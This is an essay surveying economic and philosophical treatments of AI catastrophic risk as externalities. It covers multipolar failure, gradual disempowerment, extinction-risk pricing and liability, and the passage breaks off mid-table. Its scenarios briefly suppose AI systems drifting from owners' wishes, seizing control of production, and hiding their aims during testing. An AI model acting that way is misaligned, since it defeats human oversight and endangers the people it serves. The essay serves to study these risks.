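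People who favour alignment work might reply that an aligned superintelligence could help to build defences, whereas a match can't help to put out a fire. Its developers could also give it a rule against creating technologies faster than institutions can handle them. It might well recognise a dangerous line of research early, since physicists thought of a nuclear chain reaction years before anyone discovered fission. Nielsen answers that somebody else's system would lack the rule. That answer works unless the aligned systems stay far enough ahead to stop the others, and then people would have to worry about who controls the aligned systems.

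Another reply is that stronger institutions and better defences offer only temporary protection. Some think lasting safety requires something more reliable than any human institution, and that only an aligned superintelligence would be reliable enough. But a system in that role would have to overrule governments, which would be unlikely to welcome this.

The most practical objection is to Nielsen's view that loss of control is just one example of too much destructive power in one place. Even if that's true, what people should do depends heavily on whether they can control a superintelligence. If they can, countries might agree to build it together under strict limits. Otherwise, they should avoid building it until they can control it, or prepare to live with something they don't control.

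The match comparison is a persuasive argument against the view that aligning individual systems would be enough. It gives much less reason to think such work is useless, and Nielsen does want AI systems that don't go rogue. He would redefine alignment as a task for a whole civilisation, which has to supply enough safety for each new technology it develops while preserving humane values. He points out that even machines that had replaced humanity would need to worry about their own successors.

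### Harm between AI systems

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) ask how AI could contribute to human extinction. They quote an earlier observation that extinction risks are market failures, because a person who pays to reduce one gets no perceptible benefit. They call an AI technology "prepotent" if it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and nobody could stop it. A prepotent technology would not have to be superintelligent. People can survive only within a narrow range of conditions, and machines could keep operating outside it.

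In *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, Critch said he expected existential risk to come most likely "through externalities" between systems with different designers and owners. He compared this to the pollution from people driving to work.

For example, suppose that each of 100 companies could gain $10 million by letting its AI systems run without human checks, and that each company that does this causes $1 million of damage to every company, including itself. Dropping the checks makes a company $9 million better off whatever the others do. But if all of them drop the checks, each gains $10 million and suffers $100 million of damage. Pigou's remedy would be to charge each company the $99 million that it costs the others. A national government might do that, but nobody has the authority to do it across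 countries, and any country that held its own companies back would lose business to the rest.

Critch also thinks that harm is harder to prevent when nobody is clearly responsible for preventing it. He describes a patient who gets a large bill because nobody obtained the insurer's approval for a neurology appointment. The doctor's office could have asked for it, the doctor could have noticed that it was missing, and the patient could have called the insurer. All of them wanted the patient to get treatment. He expects companies to work hard on the safety problems that the public will blame them for, and fears that the other problems will cause human extinction.

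He therefore disagrees with many people in his field about what researchers should work on. Getting an AI system to do what its customer wants is profitable, so companies will pay for that anyway. Few people have a financial reason to work out how systems belonging to rival companies or countries could keep agreements with one another. Krueger, his co-author, doubts that economic incentives will solve even the single-customer problem well enough or soon enough.

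### The production web

Critch turned the argument into a story in a 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. It begins with technology companies selling an AI management assistant that studies a firm's finances and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find it can do almost all their work. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so nearly every industry adopts it.

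In one scenario, the most automated firms trade fastest with one another. Firms in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing gradually form a network called the production web, which can run without anything from outside. Software and robots replace almost all workers, who receive generous retirement packages. People enjoy plentiful, cheap goods. The firms find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators with little to audit. Board members can no longer tell whether the firms are serving people or merely keeping them content, and nobody can win a court case against companies that make consumers so much better off.

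By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the firms' facilities are well defended and people rely on them for basic needs. The firms no longer have to please anyone. They gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

Critch then changes the details. In one version, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate too and governments demand detailed reports, but some countries loosen their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or lose influence. Each version ends the same way because the competition to produce more remains. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it tends to continue whoever carries out each step. He compares it to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one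 of them wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up, so it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than to keep one person away.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that the story is about AI systems that don't do what their owners want, since the companies' shareholders end up dead. He asked why an AI system that served the shareholders would keep maximising production after this stopped benefiting them. He argued that an aligned AI chief executive would explain to the board where things were heading. If oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to get oxygen for people as to get electricity for factories.

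Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition gradually reduces it. In his version, the AI chief executive consults the board often at first. The consultations slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to consult less, even after it warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well. Every board wants the others to stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement. A system that preserved 99.99% of what people value at each step would preserve practically nothing after a million steps if the losses compounded. Christiano still considered a system that keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what they really want to be a standard example of misalignment.

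They also disagree about how much ground a company would lose to competitors by looking after people. Christiano imagined an economy in which investors on average save and reinvest 99% of their income, while one investor reinvests 95% and can spend the rest on human needs. He estimated that this investor's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000 times larger. If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of saving, the loss is closer to a third, which helps his case. Critch agreed that supporting people costs very little in the long run. He was more worried about the early years, when careless firms might gain an advantage and others might feel they had to copy them.

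Another participant in the debate, Carl Shulman, pointed out that a handful of governments and the companies under their authority are powerful enough to force a slowdown. They would also have a strong motive to do so if their AI advisers honestly told them that competition was about to kill everyone, including them. This is a good objection to Critch's version of the story, in which governments seem to notice the danger only when it's too late. But it assumes the advisers are honest, which means somebody has already solved much of the alignment problem.

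Christiano and Critch could both be right about the production web. A factory's smoke is a failure of engineering, because a better filter would remove it, and also an externality, because the owner saves money by not fitting one. Misaligned AI could be similar. Christiano wants to invent alignment techniques that work like a good filter, and Critch wants an agreement that makes everyone use them. Their dispute is largely about how expensive these techniques will be. Hardly any agreement would be necessary if they were cheap and did not slow anyone down, but inventing them would not be enough if they were expensive.

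### Dafoe on structure and institutions

In a shorter story in the same post, two hostile countries use AI to watch each other's weapons. Each sets its system to retaliate with full force if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In Critch's second version, people make the final decision, but the outcome is the same because they are ordered to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack.

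More reliable detectors would make this war less likely. But the two countries had also chosen to protect themselves by threatening each other with annihilation, and had no way to calm a crisis. Allan Dafoe and Remco Zwetsloot call this kind of danger structural risk, because it comes from the relationship between the parties and not only from an accident or bad intentions.

Dafoe therefore sees much of AI governance as adapting institutions to the externalities AI produces. This gives externality ethics more remedies than Pigou's tax. Neither country in the story could tax the other, but they could negotiate a treaty, allow inspections or set up a hotline. The approach still needs institutions that can change fast enough, and part of the difficulty in the story is that decisions are made in minutes, while a treaty takes years.

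### Small harms that add up to a collapse

Critch's stories end with systems that people can't stop, but *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a catastrophe that doesn't require such powerful systems. Most writers on existential risk have in mind what Kasirzadeh calls decisive risk, an abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently cripples civilisation. The philosopher Toby Ord even includes a single decisive moment in his definition of existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh's alternative is accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken a society until a further shock, perhaps a modest one, causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

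The smaller disruptions in her "perfect storm" scenario are familiar. As *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises it, AI assistants manipulate people, security threats multiply, surveillance spreads, trust declines, and AI destabilises the economy and undermines people's rights. Each problem makes the others harder to deal with. A population that doesn't trust its officials, for example, may ignore them during a cyberattack.

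Critics of technology were already worried about these diffuse harms and interaction effects. If Kasirzadeh is right, people who study biased or manipulative software and people who fear extinction are partly working on the same problem. She presents this as an advantage of her view, and it is one, since the two groups have often treated each other as a distraction.

Kasirzadeh's account is harder to fit to Pigou's rule. If a bridge can safely carry 40 tonnes, one more lorry does no damage when the load is 20 tonnes but brings the bridge down when it is 40. A toll based on the damage from one more lorry would be zero until the bridge reached its limit, so engineers post a weight limit instead. A government could limit AI's harms in a similar way if it knew how much harm its society could bear. Kasirzadeh suggests that experts might estimate such thresholds from past trends and regular monitoring,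 but she leaves setting them to others.

Kasirzadeh also has to explain why the collapse would be permanent. Countries have recovered from world wars, plagues and hyperinflation, often with help from places that suffered less. She would answer that today's economies and institutions are so connected that failures could spread everywhere and reinforce one another. That makes a worldwide collapse more plausible, but even a collapse that lasted a century wouldn't be permanent if people could eventually recover.

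### Losing influence while the economy grows

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), including Krueger, think that humanity could lose control without any collapse. They begin by asking why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. Voting and consumer choice are part of the answer, but they think a larger part, which people overlook, is that economies and states have always needed human work. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply a customer's coffee, and the customer can pay for it mostly because somebody needs the customer's labour too. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to workers for more than a century.

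AI could end that dependence. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to do more complex ones. If AI can do those too, companies that insist on human workers or close human supervision will lose to competitors that don't. Young people will have less reason to spend years learning skills that machines may soon have, and employers will have less reason to train them, which will make switching to machines even more attractive.

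The political effects could make this hard to reverse. A state that gets its taxes from AI companies instead of its citizens' work depends less on their cooperation, so it has less reason to give them a say. AI may also make the state better at influencing what citizens think, and the companies can use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

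In the milder of the two outcomes they describe, people stay rich through investments or a basic income but have less and less influence over what the economy produces. GDP might grow quickly while an increasing share of it goes to computing that benefits no one. In the worse outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

Much of this harm is a pecuniary externality, like the falling wages in Korinek's most extreme scenario. Kulveit and colleagues add that the change could weaken the state, which would have to tax the winners and support the losers. An economist who relies on the state to compensate people afterwards assumes that it will still have a reason to do so.

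Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe societies that slide towards disaster without resisting. Their scenarios include much feedback that speeds the slide and none that slows it. But people form movements, go on strike and change their minds about a technology. Their beliefs can also alter the outcome, as when depositors who fear that a bank will fail cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

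Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this. They ask whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it, and answer that the companies' growing power over politics and culture would make resistance harder. The two sides disagree mainly about which force is stronger, and neither has measured it. Oil states offer an imperfect comparison. Many governments that live on oil revenue give their citizens little say, which supports Kulveit and colleagues. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in where a government's money comes from, although Norwegians still work and pay taxes.

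Resistance might not make the transition safer, either. Jedlička expects that the mere belief that superintelligence is near could set off major social conflict, which he calls a "social singularity". A country in turmoil might regulate AI strictly or race to build it first.

The forecast's starting point is also in some doubt. Kulveit and colleagues describe present-day economies and governments as fairly well aligned with what people want. Battistoni, who argues that markets already leave collective choices to prices that nobody is responsible for, would probably find that too generous. If Battistoni is right, the forecast could still hold, but AI would be worsening an old problem.

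*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) groups accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment as dangers that involve many agents and have no single defining event. It recommends that much of the protection come late in the causal chain, from managing how AI enters society and ensuring that people's needs are met. This approach would suit an economist, since societies already have experience with both. But it may not satisfy Kulveit and colleagues, because people whose needs are met can still lose their influence.

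### The case of a single system that seizes control

These writers say little about a single AI system that outwits its developers and takes over. Kulveit and colleagues deliberately describe a danger that doesn't require AI systems to seek power together. Kasirzadeh keeps decisive risk as a separate hypothesis. In 2021 Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that competing cultures would loosen their control over AI until humanity died out this century, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by one system.

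Nielsen tries to include unprecedented AI by treating a rogue superintelligence as a recipe for ruin in its own right. The fit is awkward because he defines such a recipe as something cheap that a small group could use, and the first superintelligence would probably be very expensive. A rogue system also might not need any new discovery. If AI already ran most robots and power stations, it could simply stop supplying people with what they need.

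Externalities can explain part of the risk of AI takeover. As Korinek pointed out, a developer that stands to gain enormous wealth while everyone shares the danger will take more risk than it should. But the danger doesn't depend on externalities. Suppose a single world authority with no rivals built the system, represented everybody, and counted every possible loss. There would be no outsiders to bear the cost, yet the authority could still train a system that hid its aims during testing.

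The Castle Bravo nuclear test involved both an externality and a scientific error. It harmed people in the Marshall Islands who had not chosen it. The explosion was also two and a half times as large as planned because its designers were wrong about lithium-7, and they would have been just as wrong if the United States had agreed beforehand to pay for all the damage. Expecting to pay might have made them check their assumptions more carefully, but they would still not have known which assumption to check.

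## Can an irreversible catastrophe be weighed as a cost?

If an AI company did agree to pay for all the damage it might do, its bill would have to include a charge for a small chance of killing everyone. Nielsen thought the right tax on a system able to do that would have practically no upper limit. Economists who have calculated it usually get a finite figure. No payment could make up for certain extinction, but people often accept small chances of death for something they want, such as a day at the beach or the higher pay of a dangerous job.

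Government agencies use such choices to estimate the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones takes $10 million as a typical American figure for a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live, which makes a year of life worth about $250,000. Average consumption is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

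### The highest risk worth taking

Imagine an AI system that will either kill everyone at once, with probability p, or permanently raise each person's consumption from 1 to c. Let u(c) stand for how good a year of life is at consumption c, and count death as 0. Anyone who refuses the gamble gets u(1) every year. Anyone who accepts gets u(c) with probability 1 − p and otherwise nothing. The gamble is only just worth taking when the two are equal:

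(1 − p) × u(c) = u(1), so p = 1 − u(1)/u(c)

We can measure u in years of present consumption, so that a little extra consumption at the starting level raises u by the same amount (marginal utility starts at 1). Then u(1) is v, the value of a year of life, which is 6 on Jones's figures.

The answer depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. With log utility, u(c) = v + ln c, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. A tenfold rise in consumption increases u from 6 to about 8.3, so people should accept an extinction risk of up to 1 − 6/8.3, or about 28%, in exchange for it.

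Many economists think extra money loses value faster than log utility implies. They measure this with relative risk aversion, which is 1 for log utility. If it is 2, then u(c) = v + 1 − 1/c. The first doubling of consumption adds 1/2, the second 1/4 and the third 1/8, so no amount of wealth can add more than 1 to a life already worth 6. The highest acceptable risk for a tenfold rise in consumption falls to about 13%, and even unlimited wealth justifies a risk of only one in seven, or about 14%.

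| Consumption rises to | Highest risk, log utility | Highest risk, risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times today's | 6% | 5% |
| 10 times | 28% | 13% |
| 1,000 times | 54% | 14% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 14% |

In a set of slides, Jones (2025) explains the right-hand column by saying that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen TV. People who already live well would rather have more years of life than more goods.

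### The developer and the bystander

The same table shows how an extinction risk can be an external cost. Suppose everyone has log utility and starts from the same consumption. A developer whose consumption would rise 1,000-fold should accept a risk of up to 54%, while a bystander whose consumption would rise by half should accept only 6%. If the actual risk is 20%, the developer goes ahead and the bystander is worse off.

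To accept a 20% risk, the bystander would need consumption to rise about 4.5-fold, not 1.5-fold. For an average American, the difference is about $120,000 a year for life. Nobody can pay this to the dead, so it has to be a price for bearing the risk, agreed while everyone is alive, though how anyone would collect it remains an open question.

The developer could give away more than 99% of the new wealth and still find the gamble worthwhile, but that money would compensate only about 330 bystanders. Unless very many other people gained nearly as much as the developer, the project would fail even the weaker economic test of whether the winners could compensate the losers.

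With risk aversion of 2, the developer's limit drops to 14% and the bystander's to 5%, so both would refuse a 20% risk. The externality is therefore largest when developers still value more wealth long after most people would have stopped caring about it. Jones wonders in the slides whether entrepreneurs are "not very risk averse". Developers may also want fame or expect a rival to build the system anyway, but the formula includes neither factor.

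Bystanders also differ. On the same curve, someone who consumes half as much as the average American should accept an extinction risk of up to 29% for unlimited riches, twice the average American's limit, because extra consumption matters more to the poorer person. Everyone faces the same extinction risk, so no single level suits both people.

The formula also leaves out consent. A patient might sensibly accept a 6% risk of dying in an operation that could greatly improve their life, but the surgeon would still need their consent. A developer who imposed a 5% risk on the bystander without asking would pass the test in the table. Battistoni's complaint about arbitrary power would still apply, even if the bystander benefited on average.

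### Longer lives and future people

The example also leaves out that AI might cure diseases and that extinction would prevent future people from being born, both of which Jones's models include.

In Jones's main comparison, the economy grows by 2% a year without AI and by 10% with it, but adopting AI carries a one-off risk of killing everyone. People live for 100 years on average. He then asks how the highest acceptable risk would change if AI immediately made consumption infinite, or if it halved the death rate, doubling life expectancy.

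| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly log) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The 7.1% in the middle is about half the 14% from the simpler example. People who refuse AI in Jones's model still get richer at 2% a year, so they give up less by refusing.

Longer life makes a much larger difference than more money. A person who is already rich gains little from consuming more, but an extra year of life is worth about as much as a year lost to extinction. Jones sums this up by saying that only the total risk of death matters, whether from cancer or from AI.

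These cutoffs depend heavily on the assumptions. In a simpler model, Jones lets society choose how long to run an AI system, with consumption growing at 10% a year and a fixed chance of extinction each year. If that chance is 1%, people with log utility should run the system for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three total risk of extinction. If it is 2%, they should switch the system off immediately. Jones says both values are "completely made up".

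If AI only makes people richer, putting more weight on the distant future makes Jones's model more cautious. The acceptable risk of extinction falls towards zero, because an endless series of generations is at stake. But if AI also halves the death rate, the effect reverses, and in one case the acceptable risk exceeds 90%. With the same number of births each year, doubling life expectancy doubles the population, so a planner who adds up everybody's well-being would accept a 50% chance of extinction to achieve it.

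That result depends on the model's assumption that the death rate would never fall without AI, so refusing AI means giving up longer lives for ever. If ordinary medicine would bring the same gains a century later, people in the distant future would lose little from refusing AI, and most of the benefit of gambling on it would go to people alive now.

Jones also points out that, in the model, a 10% chance of human extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since either gives each person a 10% chance of dying. Many people feel that the risk of extinction is worse. Derek Parfit gave a reason for this in *Reasons and Persons*, where he compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because the surviving 1% could rebuild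 civilisation and have descendants for a very long time. If Parfit is right, the cutoffs should be lower, though his comparison isn't enough to work out by how much.

### What safety is worth

Another way to price the risk is to ask what people should pay to reduce it. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit a disease that killed about 0.3% of those it infected. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than GDP per person.

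His baseline case assumes a 1% risk of extinction that arrives in ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Even if people care only about themselves, they should spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for a decade, or more than $4 trillion a year in the United States. This would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If they also cared about one future generation as large as the present one, they should spend 29.5%.

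Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn from wide ranges, including an extinction risk between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

The model's least certain input is how much spending on safety research would reduce extinction risk. Traffic engineers can count deaths before and after they put up a crash barrier, but nobody has seen how extinction risk responds to a trillion dollars of research. If spending were only a fifth as effective as in the baseline, the best amount to spend would be nothing. The model is therefore a better argument for finding out what works than for any particular budget. It also supports the usual economic diagnosis of an externality, since Jones thinks the actions of AI companies clearly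 have "huge externalities" and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

### Disasters that people survive

A harm can be irreversible without causing extinction. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model disasters in which society survives but can't stop using a harmful technology. In their example, a school system adopts chatbots, later learns that they harm pupils, and can't get rid of them.

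Each industry in the model chooses when to switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. There is a 20% chance that the technology has disastrous uses, which would appear after 20 years on average. Half the industries that had switched by then could not switch back. Those industries would do damage worth between one and five times their output, and the damage would grow as the technology improved. Each year that passes without a disaster makes a future disaster less likely.

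With these figures, society should take about 40 years to adopt the technology fully if it grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Adoption should be slower in the second case because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and when the long-run gains are enormous, a few years' delay loses only a small part of them. The result reverses for industries where the damage would be smaller than what the technology produces.

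Firms switch too early because they bear only part of the damage. The tax that corrects this is Pigou's, adjusted for uncertainty:

tax = yearly chance of disaster × chance of being stuck × damage to others ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

The division turns a growing yearly loss into a single present value. For example, a disaster might do damage worth four times an industry's output, with the industry bearing half of that itself. At the start, the yearly chance of disaster is 1% and the chance of being stuck is 50%. With a discount rate of 4% and growth of 2.6%, the tax comes to about 71% of the industry's output. With growth of 3.8%, it is five times the output, which no firm could pay, so the tax would amount to a ban until the danger looked smaller. The tax can therefore become very large without any threat of extinction if the technology grows nearly as fast as people discount the future.

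Acemoglu and Lensman measure all damage in lost goods, and they note that this may be wrong for existential risk. Their model suits disinformation or cyberattacks better. Even for those harms, a single tax rate for every industry may fail, because the industries that do the most harm may bear the least of it. A social media company, for example, could profit from disinformation that is disastrous for a democracy.

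### The dismal theorem

So far, each calculation has assumed that the expected loss is finite. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that it might not be. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, called the result the dismal theorem. It goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody knows how widely outcomes could vary. People estimate the spread from past observations, which include few extreme cases or none.
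2. The true spread might be much larger than the estimate, so a sensible forecaster gives extreme outcomes more probability than a bell curve would. Statisticians say that the distribution has a fat tail.
3. As consumption falls towards zero, each extra bit of it becomes more valuable, without limit.
4. Far enough along the tail, this value grows faster than the probability shrinks. The expected value of a little extra consumption in the future is then infinite, and people today should sacrifice almost anything to provide it.

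On a bell curve, an outcome more than three standard deviations above the average has a probability of only 0.13% (Conte and Kelly 2021), and the probabilities soon become negligible beyond that. In a fat-tailed distribution, they fall much more slowly. Suppose each worse outcome is half as likely as the one before but three times as bad. Each outcome then adds one and a half times as much to the expected loss as the one before, and the total grows without limit. If each were only one and a half times as bad, the total would approach a finite limit. A forecaster can learn about ordinary outcomes from more data, but very little about the far end of the tail.

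Weitzman avoided recommending that people sacrifice everything by setting a minimum level of consumption, which stands for the end of civilisation, and giving survival a very large but finite value. But the answer then depends on that value, which nobody knows. With risk aversion of 2, his formula implies that people should give up about 83% of their consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of catastrophe if survival is worth 1,000 times present consumption, but 33% if it is worth 100 times.

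He was writing about climate change, but he listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen other nightmare scenarios. He considered climate change more worrying than any of them but admitted that this might be little more than intuition.

### Nordhaus's reply

The economist William Nordhaus answered with an example about earthquakes. Suppose officials plan for the worst earthquake likely in a century and ban building within 100 metres of a fault. If they then consider rarer and stronger earthquakes, the safe distance usually soon stops changing much. If the dismal theorem applied, the distance would go from 200 metres to 400 to 1,000 and keep growing, so there would be no best policy.

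In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) argued that the expected loss from a catastrophe is infinite only if the tail is very fat or people are extremely averse to risk. He checked how fat the tail is using falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Severe falls were common, but the worst were rare enough that the expected loss would be infinite only if risk aversion were about 4 or more, which he thought was higher than people normally show. He also used 400,000 years of ice-core data to put an upper limit on how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide could cause.

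Neither check works well for AI. The countries in his sample had neighbours that could trade with them or send aid, and no historical record could include a disaster that left nobody to record it. There is also no evidence comparable to ice cores for estimating the limits of what a superintelligence could do.

Nordhaus's other objection applies better. He imagines an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. Weitzman's assumption about near-zero consumption implies that they should pay, however unlikely a collision is, even if the probability is 1 divided by a number with a million zeros. Nobody would do this, so Nordhaus would treat the loss as enormous but finite.

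The formula behind the 14% figure has the same flaw at its lower end. With risk aversion of 2, u falls below zero when consumption is less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. The formula then counts life as worse than death, although most people in history lived on less. It is more believable for people who are getting richer, which is how Jones uses it. If extinction counts as zero, no one can lose more by it than the value of the life they have, so the expected loss can't become infinite. This limit would not apply to a future in which people survived but suffered so badly that they would rather be dead.

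Nordhaus also noticed that the dismal theorem doesn't compare policies. If nobody could prevent the worst asteroid strikes, their probability wouldn't affect what people should do. People can decide whether to build a dangerous AI system, so its worst outcomes matter. But refusing to build it could also end in disaster, such as a pandemic that the system would have stopped. If the expected loss is infinite either way, the theorem gives no reason to prefer one choice to the other.

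Weitzman and Nordhaus later sounded closer in their views. Weitzman (2011) was much more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, found no universal rule for deciding when cost-benefit analysis applies.

### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Philosophers have a version of the asteroid problem called Pascal's mugging. In Nick Bostrom's telling, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with an astronomical reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, but if the value of a reward has no limit, the mugger can always name one large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Someone who wanted money for AI safety could similarly claim that the future might contain trillions of trillions of people, and that even a tiny chance of saving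 them outweighs everything else.

Ignoring very small probabilities doesn't solve the problem. Weitzman objected that any cutoff is arbitrary, and a cutoff also encourages people to divide a large risk into small ones. If regulators ignored every extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 or less, they would approve 1,000 training runs that each carried a 1 in 10,000 risk. Together these would have almost a 10% chance of killing everyone.

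It works better to limit how good or bad an outcome can be, as a risk aversion of 2 does for the benefits of consumption. But Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that someone whose values have an upper limit will sometimes refuse a slightly smaller chance of success, however much better the reward. Without such a limit, the mugger's argument applies again.

Most arguments about AI don't need to settle this, because the risks they discuss aren't that small. Quiggin (2018), in *why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, points out that climate scientists call anything with a probability below 5% "extremely unlikely". Most risks people insure against, such as car crashes, fall in that range. Jones's cutoffs for faster growth alone are between 2% and 5% when risk aversion is 2 or 3, so a 1% risk would be an ordinary input to the calculation. Pascal's mugging becomes relevant if the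 risk is a billion times smaller and only the size of the future makes it seem important.

### Can deaths be added up?

Some philosophers reject adding up harms to different people. John Taurek argued in 1977 that when several people each suffer a harm, nobody suffers the total, so the total has no moral weight of its own. T. M. Scanlon imagined a worker trapped under equipment at a television station, receiving painful electric shocks during a World Cup match. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast. Scanlon thought we should rescue him at once, however many millions are watching, because no single viewer's loss comes close to his.

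This objection does not defeat the break-even formula, because the formula compares one person's possible gain with the same person's possible loss. A planner adds across people when weighing the developer's gain against other people's risk. With log utility and a 10% extinction risk, the developer's expected gain outweighs the expected losses of 23 bystanders. A planner who adds up well-being would therefore approve the project in a world with 20 bystanders for every developer. Scanlon would compare people one at a time. A bystander who faces death for too small a benefit has a serious complaint, and the developer, who would live comfortably without the project, has a much weaker one.

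In 1978 John Broome raised a different problem, that people accept a finite price for a small risk of death only because they don't know who will die. If they knew, the victim might refuse any amount of money, and Broome doubted that ignorance of the victim's name could make the death acceptable. This is a strong objection to pricing deaths on a building site, where some workers will die and the rest will keep their higher wages. In an extinction gamble, everyone lives or everyone dies, so no one dies while others benefit, and in this respect extinction is easier to price than an ordinary accident.

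Forbidding people to impose any risk of death on others without their agreement, as a defender of individual rights might, would rule out driving, since every driver puts pedestrians at some risk. Driving seems acceptable partly because most people share both its benefits and its danger. The bystander who gets 1.5 times as much consumption while the developer gets 1,000 times as much also benefits, but gets a poor share.

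### Technologies that change what people want

The formula assumes that people judge their lives the same way before and after AI arrives. Suppose they rate their lives today at 6, and rate a future in which machines do everything for them at 5 because they would hate to be so dependent. After a few years in that future, they would rate it at 12 and still rate their old lives at 6. Their later preferences would justify accepting a risk of up to 50% to get there, while their present ones justify none.

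People already make choices that change what they value. L. A. Paul's example is having a child, which can change what parents care about so much that they can't judge the choice properly beforehand. Richard Pettigrew suggests giving some weight to the values of a person's past, present and future selves. That may help parents, but it is less useful if a company can choose what its customers' future selves will value, because the company could make almost any product look good by training people to like it.

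Jon Elster used the fable of the fox and the grapes to explain why satisfaction can mislead. The fox can't reach the grapes, so it decides they are sour and is content without them, but it is no better fed. A regulator would therefore want to know how people came to like their new lives, and whether they would still approve if they understood how that had happened. A stricter rule would count a change as a gain only if people preferred it both before and after. In the example, this would rule out any risk, but it might also have blocked compulsory schooling wherever parents disliked it at first.

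The objection therefore makes the benefits of AI harder to measure, but it doesn't change the cost of extinction. The people who would die have preferences now, and they value their lives at 6. Loss of control is harder to assess, because people might survive it with altered preferences.

### AI systems among those affected

AI systems might be among the outsiders who bear external costs. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or otherwise matter morally in the near future. If an AI system can suffer, a company that runs a million copies of it in miserable conditions imposes a large external cost that nobody records.

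Counting the well-being of AI systems could also make human extinction look less bad. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out that digital minds might be very cheap to copy and might get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. If such minds replaced humanity and had lives worth at least 6 for every human life lost, a planner who only adds up well-being would accept any probability of extinction. Most people would find this monstrous. One reply is that a new mind's happiness does nothing for the person who died to make room for it, just as the viewers' enjoyment does nothing for Scanlon's trapped worker.

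Weighing costs against benefits is also difficult in practice because an AI company, unlike a factory, could create more parties to support its side of a dispute. It could make a billion copies of a system and say that each would benefit from a new data centre. Asking the systems what they want wouldn't settle the matter, because the company also trained them to answer. Economists couldn't rely on what the systems would pay either, since the systems have only the money their owners give them. Animal welfare laws deal with a similar problem by limiting what a farmer may do to a hen, without putting a price on the hen's welfare.

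## Who can be made to answer for the harm?

Putting a price on a risk changes behaviour only if someone has to pay it. Pigou and Coase could take payment for granted because a court can make a factory owner or a cattle-raiser pay. A company that caused a catastrophe with AI might owe far more than its assets could cover, and in the worst case no one would survive to claim compensation.

### Four ways to make a company pay

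Suppose a company's AI agents might damage other firms' computers. A government can let the victims sue, so that a company expecting lawsuits takes more care. It can make the company buy insurance, with a premium that falls as the agents get safer. It can tax the risk, whether or not anything goes wrong. Or it can require a licence, which makes the company pay to meet a safety standard but not for any harm that still happens.

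| Tool | When the company pays | What the tool needs |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | After the harm | Victims who survive, can prove who caused the harm and can collect |
| Compulsory insurance | Before, through premiums | An insurer able to estimate the risk and pay the claims |
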